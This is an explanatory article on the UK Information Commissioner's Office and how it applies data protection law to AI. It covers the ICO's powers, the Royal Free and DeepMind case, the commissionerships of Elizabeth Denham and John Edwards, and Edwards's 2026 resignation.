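# The UK Information Commissioners and the ICO's approach to AI

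## What is the ICO, and what law does it apply to AI?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. It supervises how companies, public bodies and charities use information about people. AI developers train their systems on such information, and the systems take in more of it when people use them, so the ICO has legal powers over a good deal of what AI developers do. The UK has no general AI Act like the European Union's. British governments have left AI to existing regulators, each with the law it already had. Most of those regulators cover one sector or one kind of harm, but the ICO describes its remit in *Our lives our privacy* (2024) as the whole economy, including government. It reports a staff of over 1,000 in the same document.

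### From registrar to commission

Eric Howe became the first Data Protection Registrar in September 1984. He ran a small office in Manchester and kept a register of organisations that held personal data on computers. He could refuse applicants, remove organisations from the register, and order compliance with the principles of the new Data Protection Act. According to the ICO's *Our history*, the office received 11 complaints in its first year. The Registrar became the Data Protection Commissioner in 2000 and the Information Commissioner in 2001, when, according to The National Archives, the office also took on responsibility for the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

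For its first quarter-century the office could not fine anyone. In April 2010 it gained the power to impose fines of up to £500,000 and to carry out compulsory audits. The maximum fine rose steeply in 2018 with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK kept after Brexit as the UK GDPR. The ICO applies the UK GDPR to AI, together with the Data Protection Act 2018. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the 2025 Act) amended both and restructured the regulator. Until 30 September 2026 one person, the Information Commissioner, held all the ICO's powers; they now belong to a body with a board, the Information Commission. DCMS, the government department responsible, says in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the regulator's role and powers stay the same. The abbreviation "ICO" also remains, but it now stands for the Information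 Commission's Office (Mondaq, 2026).

Data protection is the largest part of the ICO's work, but the ICO also rules on disputes under the Freedom of Information Act between public authorities and people who ask them for information. It also enforces the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), which govern cookies and marketing by text, email and telephone. In July 2026 it searched premises across the country over unsolicited marketing linked to car finance claims (Mondaq, *ICO Executes Search Warrants To Combat Nuisance Marketing*, 2026). The law firm CMS lists smaller responsibilities, including electronic identification and the security of network and information systems.

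### Why data protection law applies to AI

The UK GDPR and the 2018 Act apply when an organisation processes personal data, whether or not it uses AI. Processing includes collecting, storing, copying, analysing and deleting data, and an AI system can involve it at three stages. First, a developer who assembles a training set from web pages, photographs or customer records processes the data of everyone who appears in it. Second, once the system is in use, people type in their own details and other people's. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, gives the newer example of an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a user's behalf) reading someone's contacts to send out invitations. Third, the output may be personal data, such as a credit score, a summary of a patient's notes or a false accusation against a named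 person.

The ICO has kept to this view as the technology has changed. In a recent report on online advertising, which the Society for Computers & Law summarises in *This week's Tech-law round-up*, it concluded that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and AI agents create no new data protection obligations but change how organisations must meet existing ones. The UK GDPR also applies to firms abroad that offer services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour there. This matters because most of the largest AI developers are American.

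### The main concepts

*Personal data* is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A pseudonymous forum post in a training set is personal data if the developer could work out who wrote it. *Data Matters April 2026* (2026), from the law firm Bevan Brittan, reports a Court of Appeal ruling on this test in litigation over a cyberattack on the retailer DSG. The court asks whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person, and it makes no difference that the attacker could not. By that reasoning, an AI developer cannot call its data anonymous merely because a thief could not identify anyone from it.

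The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions. A hospital that buys a tool for reading scans is the controller, and its supplier is a processor. If the supplier decides to use those scans to improve its own model, it becomes a controller for that purpose, with a controller's duties.

Any processing needs a *lawful basis*, one of the grounds in Article 6 of the UK GDPR. The best known is consent. Others include a contract with the person, a legal obligation and a public task, which a tax authority would probably rely on if it used a machine-learning model to look for fraud. A company that trains a model on the writing of millions of strangers has no contract with them and no practical way to ask for their consent, so it will usually rely on *legitimate interests*. To use this basis,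 the controller must have a legitimate interest (the purpose test) and need the processing to pursue it (the necessity test), and the person's interests and rights must not override that interest (the balancing test). For example, a shop that wants to train a customer-service chatbot on old support chats has a legitimate purpose in improving its service. It would fail the necessity test if chats stripped of names and addresses worked equally well, and it might fail the balancing test if customers had written about their debts or illnesses and had no reason to expect the reuse.

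*Special category data* is more sensitive personal data, such as data about someone's health, ethnicity, religious or political beliefs or sexual orientation, or biometrics used to identify them. Using it requires a condition from Article 9 as well as the lawful basis. An app that passes patients' descriptions of their symptoms to a diagnostic model needs one of these conditions, such as explicit consent.

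Controllers must also be *transparent* with people about who they are, what they do with the data and why, their lawful basis, how long they keep the data, and what rights people have. A chatbot provider, for example, must tell users if it trains future models on their conversations. The duty also applies when a controller got the data from somebody else, with some exceptions, for instance when contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort.

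Three of the rights that individuals have against a controller come up repeatedly with AI. The *right of access* lets people obtain a copy of their data, so a rejected job applicant can ask for the score that a screening tool produced. AI has also made these requests easier to write. Hunton's *UK ICO Issues Guidance on AI-Assisted Data Subject Access Requests* (2026) reports that the ICO's November 2026 guidance told organisations to assess AI-drafted requests like any others, even when they cite laws that do not exist. The *right to object* applies where the controller relies on legitimate interests or a public task. A social media user may object to the platform training a model on her posts, and the platform must then stop using them unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The *right to erasure* lets people have their data deleted in certain circumstances, such as when they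 withdraw consent. A provider can easily delete a stored chat, but removing what a model has learned from it is much harder, because a trained model does not hold a separate record for each person.

Finally, a controller must carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people. The assessment describes the processing, asks whether it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. A council that plans to rank families by predicted need for social services would have to write one before switching the system on. If a high risk remains after all measures, the controller must consult the ICO first. (Decisions that a machine takes without meaningful human involvement have rules of their own, which the 2025 Act rewrote.)

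### Powers

The ICO does much of its work without formal powers, through guidance and through supervision, meaning engagement with firms to obtain changes without an order. It receives many thousands of complaints a year and need not open an investigation into each one. In choosing its cases it looks at the risk and scale of harm, the deterrent effect, its own resources and whether an investigation would support economic growth. These criteria come from the ICO's *Data protection enforcement procedural guidance* (2025), which was still a draft at the end of September 2026. The powers themselves rest on statute. In rough order of severity, those to investigate first and those to correct or punish after them, they are:

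| Power | Effect | Route of challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | The recipient must supply information or documents | Appeal to the First-tier Tribunal |
| Interview notice (2025 Act) | An individual must attend and answer questions | Appeal to the First-tier Tribunal |
| Assessment notice | The organisation must submit to a compulsory audit; under the 2025 Act it may also have to commission an expert report | Appeal to the First-tier Tribunal |
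| Warning | Notice that planned processing is likely to break the law; not binding | Judicial review |
| Reprimand | A finding, normally public, that the organisation broke the law; not binding | Judicial review |
| Enforcement notice | A binding order to do or stop doing something | Appeal to the First-tier Tribunal |
| Penalty notice | A fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Appeal to the First-tier Tribunal |

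The ICO can send an information notice without having opened an investigation. The recipient normally has at least 28 days to answer, but the ICO can cut this to 24 hours in urgent cases. It is a crime to knowingly give a materially false answer. An assessment notice allows ICO staff to enter premises, inspect equipment, watch data being processed and interview employees who are willing.

That last limit is the reason for one of the two new powers. Under the 2025 Act, the ICO can compel anyone who works or has worked for an organisation it suspects of a breach to attend an interview, including an engineer who has left an AI company. The person may bring a lawyer, who should not be the organisation's lawyer. Anyone who fails to comply may be fined personally. The Act protects people from having to incriminate themselves, and legal advice about data protection stays privileged.

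The other new power is probably more useful for AI. According to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), the ICO can require an organisation to commission and pay for a report where the matter is particularly technical. The organisation nominates an expert, and the ICO either approves the choice or appoints someone else. The law firm Kingsley Napley compares this with the "skilled person" reviews that the Financial Conduct Authority orders from banks. A regulator whose staff cannot analyse a model themselves could use such a report to learn what went into the training data, or whether the model repeats personal details from it. According to Hersey's *UK data watchdog to use new powers* (2026), a senior ICO official made much the same point when the power took effect.

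The 2025 Act came into force in stages. The ICO's express power to demand documents took effect on 20 August 2025, and its powers over reports and interviews on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. In February 2026 the limit on fines under PECR also rose from £500,000, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). The ICO wrote in *One year on* (2026) that it aims to publish guidance before using its new powers, but will use them sooner in the most serious cases.

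After an investigation, the ICO must choose which corrective powers to use. A reprimand does not require the recipient to do anything, and the ICO generally keeps it for less serious breaches. An enforcement notice can require a controller to erase data or stop processing altogether, which for an AI developer could mean abandoning a training set. The ICO must consider whether such an order is proportionate, and says it will choose the less onerous of two equally effective measures. It can also issue both a reprimand and an enforcement notice, as it did to the Metropolitan Police in September 2026 after officers shared suspects' details on an unapproved crime-intelligence platform without an impact assessment. The enforcement notice requires the force to tighten its checks on outside technology and report on its progress.

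Before it imposes a fine, the ICO must send a notice of intent and hear the organisation's response. It must then issue any final penalty within six months, or as soon as reasonably practicable after that. Under the draft guidance, an organisation that admits the breach can settle for a reduced fine, with a smaller reduction the later it settles.

### Appeals

The recipient of a notice has 28 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent judicial body. The appellant bears the burden of proof, but the tribunal can review the facts for itself. It must allow the appeal, or substitute another decision, if the notice was unlawful or if the ICO should have used its discretion differently. A company that appeals against an information, interview or assessment notice need not comply in the meantime unless the ICO has declared the matter urgent, so an appeal can delay an investigation.

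There is no such appeal against a warning or a reprimand. An organisation that objects to one must ask the High Court (in Scotland, the Court of Session) for judicial review, in which the judge examines whether the decision was lawful but does not remake it. Anyone with a sufficient interest in the matter can apply, so a campaign group may be able to challenge a reprimand it thinks too lenient.

### The ICO among other regulators

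The ICO's principal objective is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in how organisations use it. Since the 2025 Act, it must also have regard to innovation, competition, the fight against crime, public and national security, and the particular vulnerability of children. It also has an older duty concerning economic growth. In January 2026, two ministers asked the ICO for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", and in June the government announced an advisory AI Growth Lab in which regulators explain how existing rules apply to new AI products (ICO, 2026).

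Many disputes about AI fall outside the ICO's remit. The courts decide whether copyright law allows a developer to copy novels or photographs to train a model. If a developer copies a web page that contains a photograph and personal data, the ICO can examine whether the developer had a lawful basis for using the personal data, but it cannot rule on whether the photographer's copyright was infringed. Ofcom, the communications regulator, deals with harmful content on online platforms, and the Competition and Markets Authority deals with anti-competitive conduct. Only a court, not the ICO, can award compensation to people whose data a company has misused. The ICO also cannot use assessment notices to audit the intelligence services or the processing of personal data for journalistic or academic purposes.

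One AI product may concern several regulators, so the ICO coordinates with Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum has no legal powers of its own, and each member enforces only its own law. In November 2026 the forum wrote to ministers about personal AI agents. Malcolm describes its message as a call for companies to approach the relevant regulators before launch and show that they meet their legal obligations.

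## What did the office do about AI under Elizabeth Denham?

Elizabeth Denham became Information Commissioner on 18 July 2016, after more than a decade in Canadian privacy regulation. She had trained as an archivist at the University of British Columbia. As Assistant Privacy Commissioner of Canada from 2007, she led an investigation that faulted Facebook for giving outside app developers too much access to users' profiles, a problem she later faced again in Britain. She became Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia in 2010, and in that role told the province's public car insurer that it could not use its facial recognition software to identify rioters for the police without a court order. Ministers extended her five-year British term twice while they looked for a successor, and she left on 30 November 2021.

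### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The ICO had opened its best-known AI case two months before Denham arrived. The case concerned a project that began in July 2015, when clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals in north London, asked DeepMind for help with acute kidney injury. DeepMind was a London AI company that Google had bought the year before. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function linked to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. DeepMind built Streams, a phone app that checks blood test results against a formula used across the NHS and alerts a doctor or nurse when a patient seems to be in danger. The alert includes the patient's history.

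The trust signed an eight-page agreement with Google at the end of September 2015, and on 18 November patient records began moving to servers that Google had hired. In *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Julia Powles and the journalist Hal Hodson reported that the records included every admission, discharge and transfer since 2010, five years of blood tests, and diagnoses unrelated to the kidneys, such as broken bones. Some of the patients had never had the relevant test, and some had died. The agreement also extended far beyond the app, allowing Google to build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning the scale of the transfer. The public learned of it two months later from *New Scientist*, and the ICO began to investigate in May.

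The trust defended the transfer as "direct care". NHS staff who are treating a patient may share that patient's records without asking each time, because the patient's consent is implied. The trust and DeepMind argued that this covered everyone in the dataset, because any of them might one day develop a kidney injury. Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advised the NHS on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, rejected the argument in February 2017. She told the trust that doctors could not yet rely on an app that was still being tested, so any part it played in patients' care was secondary to the purpose of the transfer.

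On 3 July 2017, Denham found that the Royal Free trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998 when it gave DeepMind the details of around 1.6 million patients, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017). Her letter to the trust, which Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* (2017) quotes at length, identifies breaches of four of the Act's principles. The processing was neither fair nor lawful, because patients did not know about it and the trust had breached its duty of confidence to them. The number of records was excessive. Patients who did not know about the transfer could not use their right under the Act to object to it. The contract did not do enough to control what DeepMind received. In an ICO blog post the same day, *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, Denham added that the trust had carried out its privacy impact assessment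 only after DeepMind had the data.

The trust signed an undertaking, a written promise that has no statutory force. It agreed to:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials;
- set out how it would meet its duty of confidence in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment;
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the ICO.

The Royal Free did not have to retrieve the records, and Streams stayed in use. At the time, the ICO could fine an organisation only for a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* says it is hard to see how the trust's failures could have met that test. One of the two lawyers who wrote the article, David Smith, was a former deputy commissioner of the ICO. Other observers found the outcome lenient. A reader of Digital Health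 pointed out that another hospital trust had received a very large fine after its contractor let old hard drives end up on eBay, while the Royal Free had handed over its records deliberately and paid nothing. (The ICO fined Brighton and Sussex University Hospitals £325,000 over such a case in 2012.)

### Why the trust answered for the breach

Under the 1998 Act, only a controller could breach the data protection principles. A processor had no direct duties to the regulator, so the blame depended on whether DeepMind was a controller or a processor. In her letter, Denham described the relationship as "one of a data controller to a data processor" and found that the Royal Free had kept its responsibilities as controller throughout.

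Powles and Hodson had argued otherwise four months earlier. A processor acts only on instructions, but they thought DeepMind had considerable freedom to decide how to store, structure and use the data, and that the trust lacked the expertise to direct this work. They cited the ICO's own guidance, which says that a firm tracking hired cars for a rental company is a controller because it uses its own secret knowledge to decide what data to collect and how to analyse it. They concluded that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, whatever the contract called it. A&O Shearman's lawyers thought the attention to DeepMind was a distraction, since the trust would have committed most of the same breaches if it had built and tested the app itself. That is a good answer on notice and consent, but it does not address the breadth of the agreement, which mattered more because the other party was Google.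 The GDPR has since put direct duties on processors, so DeepMind would be more exposed today even if the ICO still classed it as a processor.

In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and had been wrong not to publicise the work in 2015. It had replaced the original agreement with a much fuller contract in 2016.

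### What the audit found

The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit, which Royal Free London published in June 2018. According to the trust's summary, Linklaters found that the trust's use of Streams was lawful and that DeepMind used the data only to provide the app, under the trust's direction. Linklaters also confirmed that Streams contained no AI, only a simple decision tree. The most prominent AI case of Denham's term therefore concerned conventional software, although DeepMind had designed it to support AI-based alerts later.

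The audit did not settle the argument over the original transfer. The ICO had asked for an audit of the trial, but King (2018), writing for DeepMind in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, described an audit of the "current" arrangements. The campaign group medConfidential complained that the audit left out the main question the ICO and Caldicott had raised. Where Linklaters did discuss confidentiality, it proposed that sharing a record breaches no duty if the sharing would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable clinician. Denham asked Caldicott for her opinion. In her reply (National Data Guardian, 2018), Caldicott expressed "fundamental disagreement". She said the test should be what the patient would reasonably expect, and that testing an app on 1.6 million identifiable records was still not direct care.

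The ICO closed the case a year later. In its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), the office sided with Caldicott on confidentiality but found that the trust had met its undertaking and that no concerns remained about current processing. It also accepted that clinical testing had required large volumes of data to keep patients safe. In 2017 Denham had not been persuaded that 1.6 million records were necessary, and the update does not explain what had changed. A former patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone in the dataset. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024, in large part because a claim on behalf of so many people could rely only on the facts they all shared.

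### Building expertise

In March 2017, while the Royal Free inquiry was under way, the ICO published its first long treatment of AI, *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection*, which updated a 2014 paper on big data. It is a discussion paper, and the ICO asks readers not to treat it as guidance. It lists five features that distinguish the new kind of analysis: the use of algorithms to find correlations nobody had thought to look for, the opacity of the processing, a tendency to collect all the data available, the reuse of data for new purposes, and the use of new types of data, such as sensor data.

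In much of the paper, the ICO answers critics who thought data protection law was obsolete. They argued that nobody reads privacy notices, that few people could understand a complex algorithm even if someone explained it, and that regulators should therefore focus more on how organisations use data and less on how they collect it. The ICO agreed that organisations should be more accountable for their use of data, but still wanted them to be transparent, because people who do not know that an organisation has their data cannot exercise their rights. Denham applied the same reasoning to the Royal Free's patients that July. The industry body techUK (2017) welcomed the paper, which won an award at that year's international conference of privacy regulators.

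The ICO still had few people who could examine an AI system. In November 2018 it appointed Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist with degrees in philosophy and a doctorate in computer science and law, as its first research fellow in AI. His main task was to develop a method for auditing algorithms. Simon McDougall, the executive director in charge of technology policy, introduced the project the following March in *A call for participation* (McDougall, 2019). He wrote that AI was one of the ICO's top three priorities and that the auditing framework would give its staff "a solid methodology to audit AI applications". *An overview of the Auditing Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Binns and Gallo, 2019) described its two parts. The first covered governance, meaning the measures any organisation needs to have in place, and the second covered risks specific to AI. Over eight months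 Binns and his colleagues published draft ideas on a blog and asked for comments on topics including accuracy, discrimination, human review of automated decisions, and attacks that recover personal data from a trained model.

McDougall had planned to finish the project by spring 2020. The ICO published a draft for consultation that February and the final *Guidance on AI and data protection* in July. By then the project had produced advice for organisations (a later section covers its requirements) and an internal method for the ICO's auditors. Outside reaction was largely favourable. Kazim, Denny and Koshiyama's *AI auditing and impact assessment* (2021) called the draft a move forward in AI governance. According to the ICO's *A guide to AI audits*, its assurance department now uses the framework to audit organisations that build or buy AI systems. The guide presents an audit largely as a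 service to the organisation, one that raises awareness and builds public trust.

The second project began in April 2018, when the government asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to advise organisations on how to explain AI decisions to the people they affect. To get the public's views first, the partners helped convene two citizens' juries in early 2019, in Coventry and Manchester, with 36 members in all. Each jury spent five days hearing from experts and considering four uses of AI: diagnosing a stroke, matching kidney donors to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should join a rehabilitation scheme.

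The jurors' answers varied with the setting. In the two medical cases, most preferred a more accurate system to one whose decisions could be explained. In recruitment and criminal justice they gave explanation more weight, partly because a rejected applicant or an offender can use it to challenge the decision or do better next time. They generally expected an explanation from an AI system where they would expect one from a human. The 36 jurors were too few to represent the country, and after five days of expert evidence they knew far more about the subject than most people. Even so, their answers were evidence against a single rule for every AI system, and in the guidance they published in May 2020, the ICO and the Turing tell organisations to fit the explanation to the context.

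### Cambridge Analytica and political profiling

Denham's largest inquiry, which she opened in May 2017, examined how campaigns had used personal data in the 2016 referendum on EU membership. It became front-page news in March 2018. A Cambridge academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had built a personality quiz for Facebook that collected data about the people who took it and their friends. His company passed some of the data to the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that claimed to predict voters' personalities and target them accordingly. Facebook estimated that the app might have accessed the data of up to 87 million people, about a million of them in the UK.

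In October 2018 the ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the 1998 Act, for giving app developers access to people's data without clear enough consent and for failing to check what they did with it. The ICO had no evidence that Kogan had passed on British users' data, and based the fine on the risk Facebook had exposed them to. Facebook appealed, but the two sides settled a year later. Facebook dropped the appeal and paid in full without admitting liability, so no tribunal ruled on the ICO's reasoning.

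The ICO learned from the inquiry how much profiling was hidden from the public. Political parties were buying lists from data brokers and adding guesses about voters, such as their ethnicity or age, without telling them. Denham called for a pause in the targeting of political advertisements and for a statutory code of practice for campaigns. She also pursued the brokers, and in 2020 the ICO ordered the credit reference agency Experian to change how it profiled almost every adult in the country for marketing. A tribunal overturned most of that order in 2023.

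Denham's last letter to Parliament about Cambridge Analytica, in October 2020, was more sceptical about the technology. The company had mostly used ordinary commercial tools, and some of its staff had doubted its leaders' claims about the company's influence. Denham found no reason to change her earlier view that it had played no significant part in the referendum campaign. The letter disappointed people who had expected proof that the vote was manipulated, but secretly profiling people can be illegal even if the predictions are poor.

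The inquiry also exposed a gap in the ICO's powers. In March 2018 Denham announced on television that she would seek a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica's offices. It took her several days to get one, and the company knew she was coming. Parliament was then debating the bill that became the Data Protection Act 2018, and strengthened it. The Act introduced the 24-hour information notice.

### How far she used her powers

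Denham wrote in 2017 that fines would remain a last resort, and noted that only 16 of the 17,300 cases the ICO concluded in the previous year had ended in one. Her two largest fines, both for security failures, followed that approach. In 2019 the ICO announced plans to fine British Airways £183 million and the hotel group Marriott £99 million. In 2020 it fined them £20 million and £18.4 million, after hearing their arguments and taking account of the pandemic.

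Denham was more willing to issue binding orders, at least to public bodies. In November 2018 the ICO ordered the Metropolitan Police to reform its Gangs Matrix, a database that scored people by their supposed risk of gang violence. In May 2019 it ordered the tax authority, HMRC, to delete about five million voiceprints collected without valid consent for a telephone identity check. The ICO was more lenient with private companies over real-time bidding, the automated auctions that send details of web users to many advertisers at once. It reported in June 2019 that much of this trade was unlawful, but paused its investigation during the pandemic without having issued an order. The complainants, Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group and the academic Michael Veale, took the ICO to a tribunal. In August 2020 more than 20 MPs accused Denham of failing to hold the government to account over the data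 it collected in its Covid test-and-trace programme.

Nicola Perrin of Understanding Patient Data, a group that promotes public discussion of health records, praised the Royal Free ruling for showing that data protection and innovation could work together. BCS, the professional body for IT, gave Denham a medal in 2020 for the political inquiry. Both credited her with changing how organisations thought about data, as she had set out to do with AI. The ICO fined no AI developer for how it trained or ran a model during her term. It came closest on the day before she left, when it announced a provisional fine of just over £17 million against the facial recognition company Clearview AI and left the final decision to her successor. In January 2022 she joined the law firm Baker McKenzie, which had defended Facebook against the ICO while she was Commissioner, and critics called for tighter rules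 on such moves.

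## What did John Edwards change, and why did he resign?

John Edwards inherited the Clearview case when he became Information Commissioner in January 2022, and fined the company £7.5 million that May. He came from New Zealand, where he had been a lawyer specialising in information law and had advised the prime minister. He was New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner from February 2014 to December 2021, according to IDM's *Ex-NZ Privacy Chief Quits UK Watchdog Over Conduct*. In that job he could not fine anyone. His office investigated complaints and tried to settle them, and unresolved disputes went to a tribunal. In 2017 he asked for penalties of up to NZ$1 million for companies that seriously broke the law, but Parliament left them out of the Privacy Act 2020.

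Edwards was blunt about large technology companies. In 2019, after a gunman used Facebook to stream his attack on a Christchurch mosque, Edwards called the company's leaders "morally bankrupt pathological liars" in a tweet he later deleted. But the British ministers who chose him in August 2021 for a five-year term wanted a Commissioner who would promote innovation and economic growth as well as protect people's data.

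### ICO25 and certainty for business

Edwards spent his first months meeting businesses, public bodies and campaigners around the UK, and in July 2022 he published a three-year plan called ICO25. It had four objectives: to protect and empower people, to help organisations innovate responsibly, to promote openness, and to develop the ICO's own staff and culture. AI came under the first. Edwards promised to examine whether software that sifts job applications disadvantaged ethnic minorities and neurodivergent people, and whether algorithms in the benefits system harmed claimants.

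Edwards promised businesses certainty, arguing that they could invest more confidently if they knew what the law required and could predict how the regulator would enforce it. The UK GDPR consists largely of broad principles, such as fairness and necessity, which each organisation has to apply to its own case. The ICO therefore planned to publish its staff training materials and the advice it gave to individual organisations, and to offer quick answers to firms developing new products. It estimated that these and other measures would save businesses at least £100 million over three years. Such certainty need not favour business, since clear rules can also be strict. But a regulator that rarely fines anyone may reassure companies just as much, and critics came to suspect that Edwards was offering this instead.

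His speeches on AI combined encouragement with warnings. At a techUK conference in December 2023, he said 2024 could not be "the year that consumers lose trust in AI", because people who distrusted it would use it less and gain less from it. He also told companies that "non-compliance with data protection will not be profitable". A year later, he told *The Times* that the number and size of fines were a poor measure of a regulator's impact, and that fining the biggest technology companies could tie up his office in litigation for years. He had some grounds for this concern, as TikTok was then appealing against the £12.7 million fine he had imposed in 2023 over its use of children's data.

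In early 2025 the government asked regulators for ideas to help the economy grow. One of the ICO's proposals was a single set of rules for organisations that develop or use AI. Parliament could turn these rules into a statutory code of practice, which courts must take into account where relevant.

### Reprimands for public bodies

In June 2022 Edwards wrote an open letter to public authorities announcing a two-year trial in which the ICO would make more use of reprimands and enforcement notices against them and keep fines for the most serious cases. He reasoned that a fine on a company costs its shareholders, while a fine on a hospital comes out of the budget for treating patients, so people affected by a breach "get punished twice".

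The ICO still fined public bodies under the policy, but the fines were much smaller. It fined the Tavistock and Portman NHS Trust £78,400, cut from £784,800, for revealing the email addresses of patients at its gender identity clinic by sending a message without hiding the recipients. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for publishing the names and roles of its entire workforce, and said that without the policy the fine would have been £5.6 million.

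Edwards kept the policy after the trial. In the ICO's review, public bodies reported that a published reprimand damaged their reputation and got the attention of senior managers. Their evidence deserves some caution, because the policy spared them fines. In *The ICO at a Crossroads* (2026), the law firm Jenner & Block calls the ICO's reasoning coherent, since a fine on a public body uses public money to punish the public sector, but objects that the policy created two tiers of enforcement. The firm also counts nine private companies among the 29 recipients of reprimands in 2023, so Edwards did not reserve reprimands for public bodies.

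This policy matters for AI because police forces, hospitals and the benefits system use automated tools on people who cannot choose another provider. In November 2025 campaigners, academics and lawyers alleged a "collapse in enforcement activity" in a letter to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published as Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner's Performance* (2025). Their main example was the ICO's decision not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence after a leak of Afghans' personal data.

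### The AI and biometrics strategy

The ICO published its AI and biometrics strategy, *Preventing harm, promoting trust*, on 5 June 2025. Biometrics are measurements of the body, such as the shape of a face, that can identify a person. The strategy covers three problems common to many AI systems. People often do not know when a system is using their data or how it reaches its results. A system trained on skewed data may treat some groups worse than others. People harmed by a wrong result may have no practical way to challenge it.

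The ICO focused on uses where it thought the risks to people and the possible benefits were both high. These were foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses), automated decision-making in recruitment and public services, and police facial recognition. At the launch, Edwards blamed any loss of public trust on "reckless applications" of new technologies rather than the technologies themselves.

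Nine months later, the ICO reported its progress in *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026):

| Commitment | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give organisations certainty about using AI and automated decisions | Research on public attitudes published; draft guidance due "in the coming months"; code of practice awaiting regulations from the government |
| Ensure high standards in central government | Talks with departments, including the Department for Work and Pensions; conclusions due later in 2026 |
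| Set expectations for recruitment | Voluntary talks with employers and others; report due alongside the guidance |
| Scrutinise foundation model developers | Talks with 11 developers; research commissioned on harms; further policy positions to follow |
| Support proportionate police use of facial recognition | Audit summaries published for South Wales and Gwent, Essex, and Leicestershire; West Yorkshire's audit under way and Greater Manchester's due in April |
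| Anticipate emerging risks | Report on AI agents published in January 2026 |

The ICO had made most progress where it could work alone, by auditing police forces and publishing research. It had planned to consult by autumn 2025 on a draft of the code meant to give organisations certainty, but had not yet delivered the code. The government was partly responsible for the delay, because the ICO had to wait for ministers to make the regulations requiring it. Ian Murray, the minister for data, told the Commons committee on 21 April 2026 that he was laying the regulations before Parliament. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), they left the ICO discretion over the code's content because the technology was changing quickly.

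Jenner & Block saw a further risk of delay when Edwards left. A code of this kind reflects a Commissioner's views on how detailed rules should be, so a successor might reasonably want to review the draft.

### Absence without an announcement

When Murray wrote his letter, Edwards had been away from the ICO for nearly eight weeks. He had voluntarily stepped back on 26 February 2026 so that an independent investigator could examine his conduct at work. The ICO could not dismiss him because the Commissioner was a Crown appointee, not an ICO employee. Only the monarch could remove him, at the request of both Houses of Parliament.

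Edwards agreed to stay out of the ICO's offices, not to represent it in public, and to have no contact with its staff apart from his private office and the chief executive, Paul Arnold. He returned to New Zealand but remained Commissioner, received updates on the office's work and still drew his salary of £200,000 a year.

The ICO did not announce any of this. According to Computer Weekly's *Former ICO boss found using 'vulgar' language with female staff*, Edwards wrote to Arnold that he saw no need for a wider announcement to staff or the public, and Arnold told staff that Edwards was "taking leave". Arnold also assured Edwards that a Commissioner had no fixed leave entitlement and could take as much leave as he saw fit. *The Times* obtained the correspondence through a Freedom of Information request.

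Politico broke the news of the investigation in April. On 28 April, after a weekend of press reports, Arnold wrote to the Commons committee to explain the arrangements. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Chief Executive Officer, relating to ICO Governance* (2026), he said the ICO had kept the reason for the absence private to protect everyone involved and the integrity of the investigation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then responsible for the ICO, had known from the start. The committee published Arnold's letter on 14 May.

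Confidentiality is normal in a workplace investigation and protects both complainants and the person they accuse, but it does not explain why the ICO called the absence leave. The ICO could have announced, as it did in June, that Edwards had stepped back and that Arnold was running the office, without naming any complainant or describing any allegation.

### The findings and the resignation

On 10 June the ICO announced that the investigation had ended and found a "case to answer", which usually means that the evidence is serious enough to require a response. Local Government Lawyer noted that the ICO had reported no formal finding of wrongdoing and had not described the conduct. DSIT would decide the next step.

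Edwards resigned on 19 June with immediate effect. *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'* (Markson, 2026) quotes his statement, in which he disagreed with how the investigator had conducted the inquiry but accepted that his position had become "untenable". He said he had always accepted that on occasion he had "exercised poor judgement and made attempts at humour that were inappropriate and caused offence". He added that he did not want to distract from the ICO's work.

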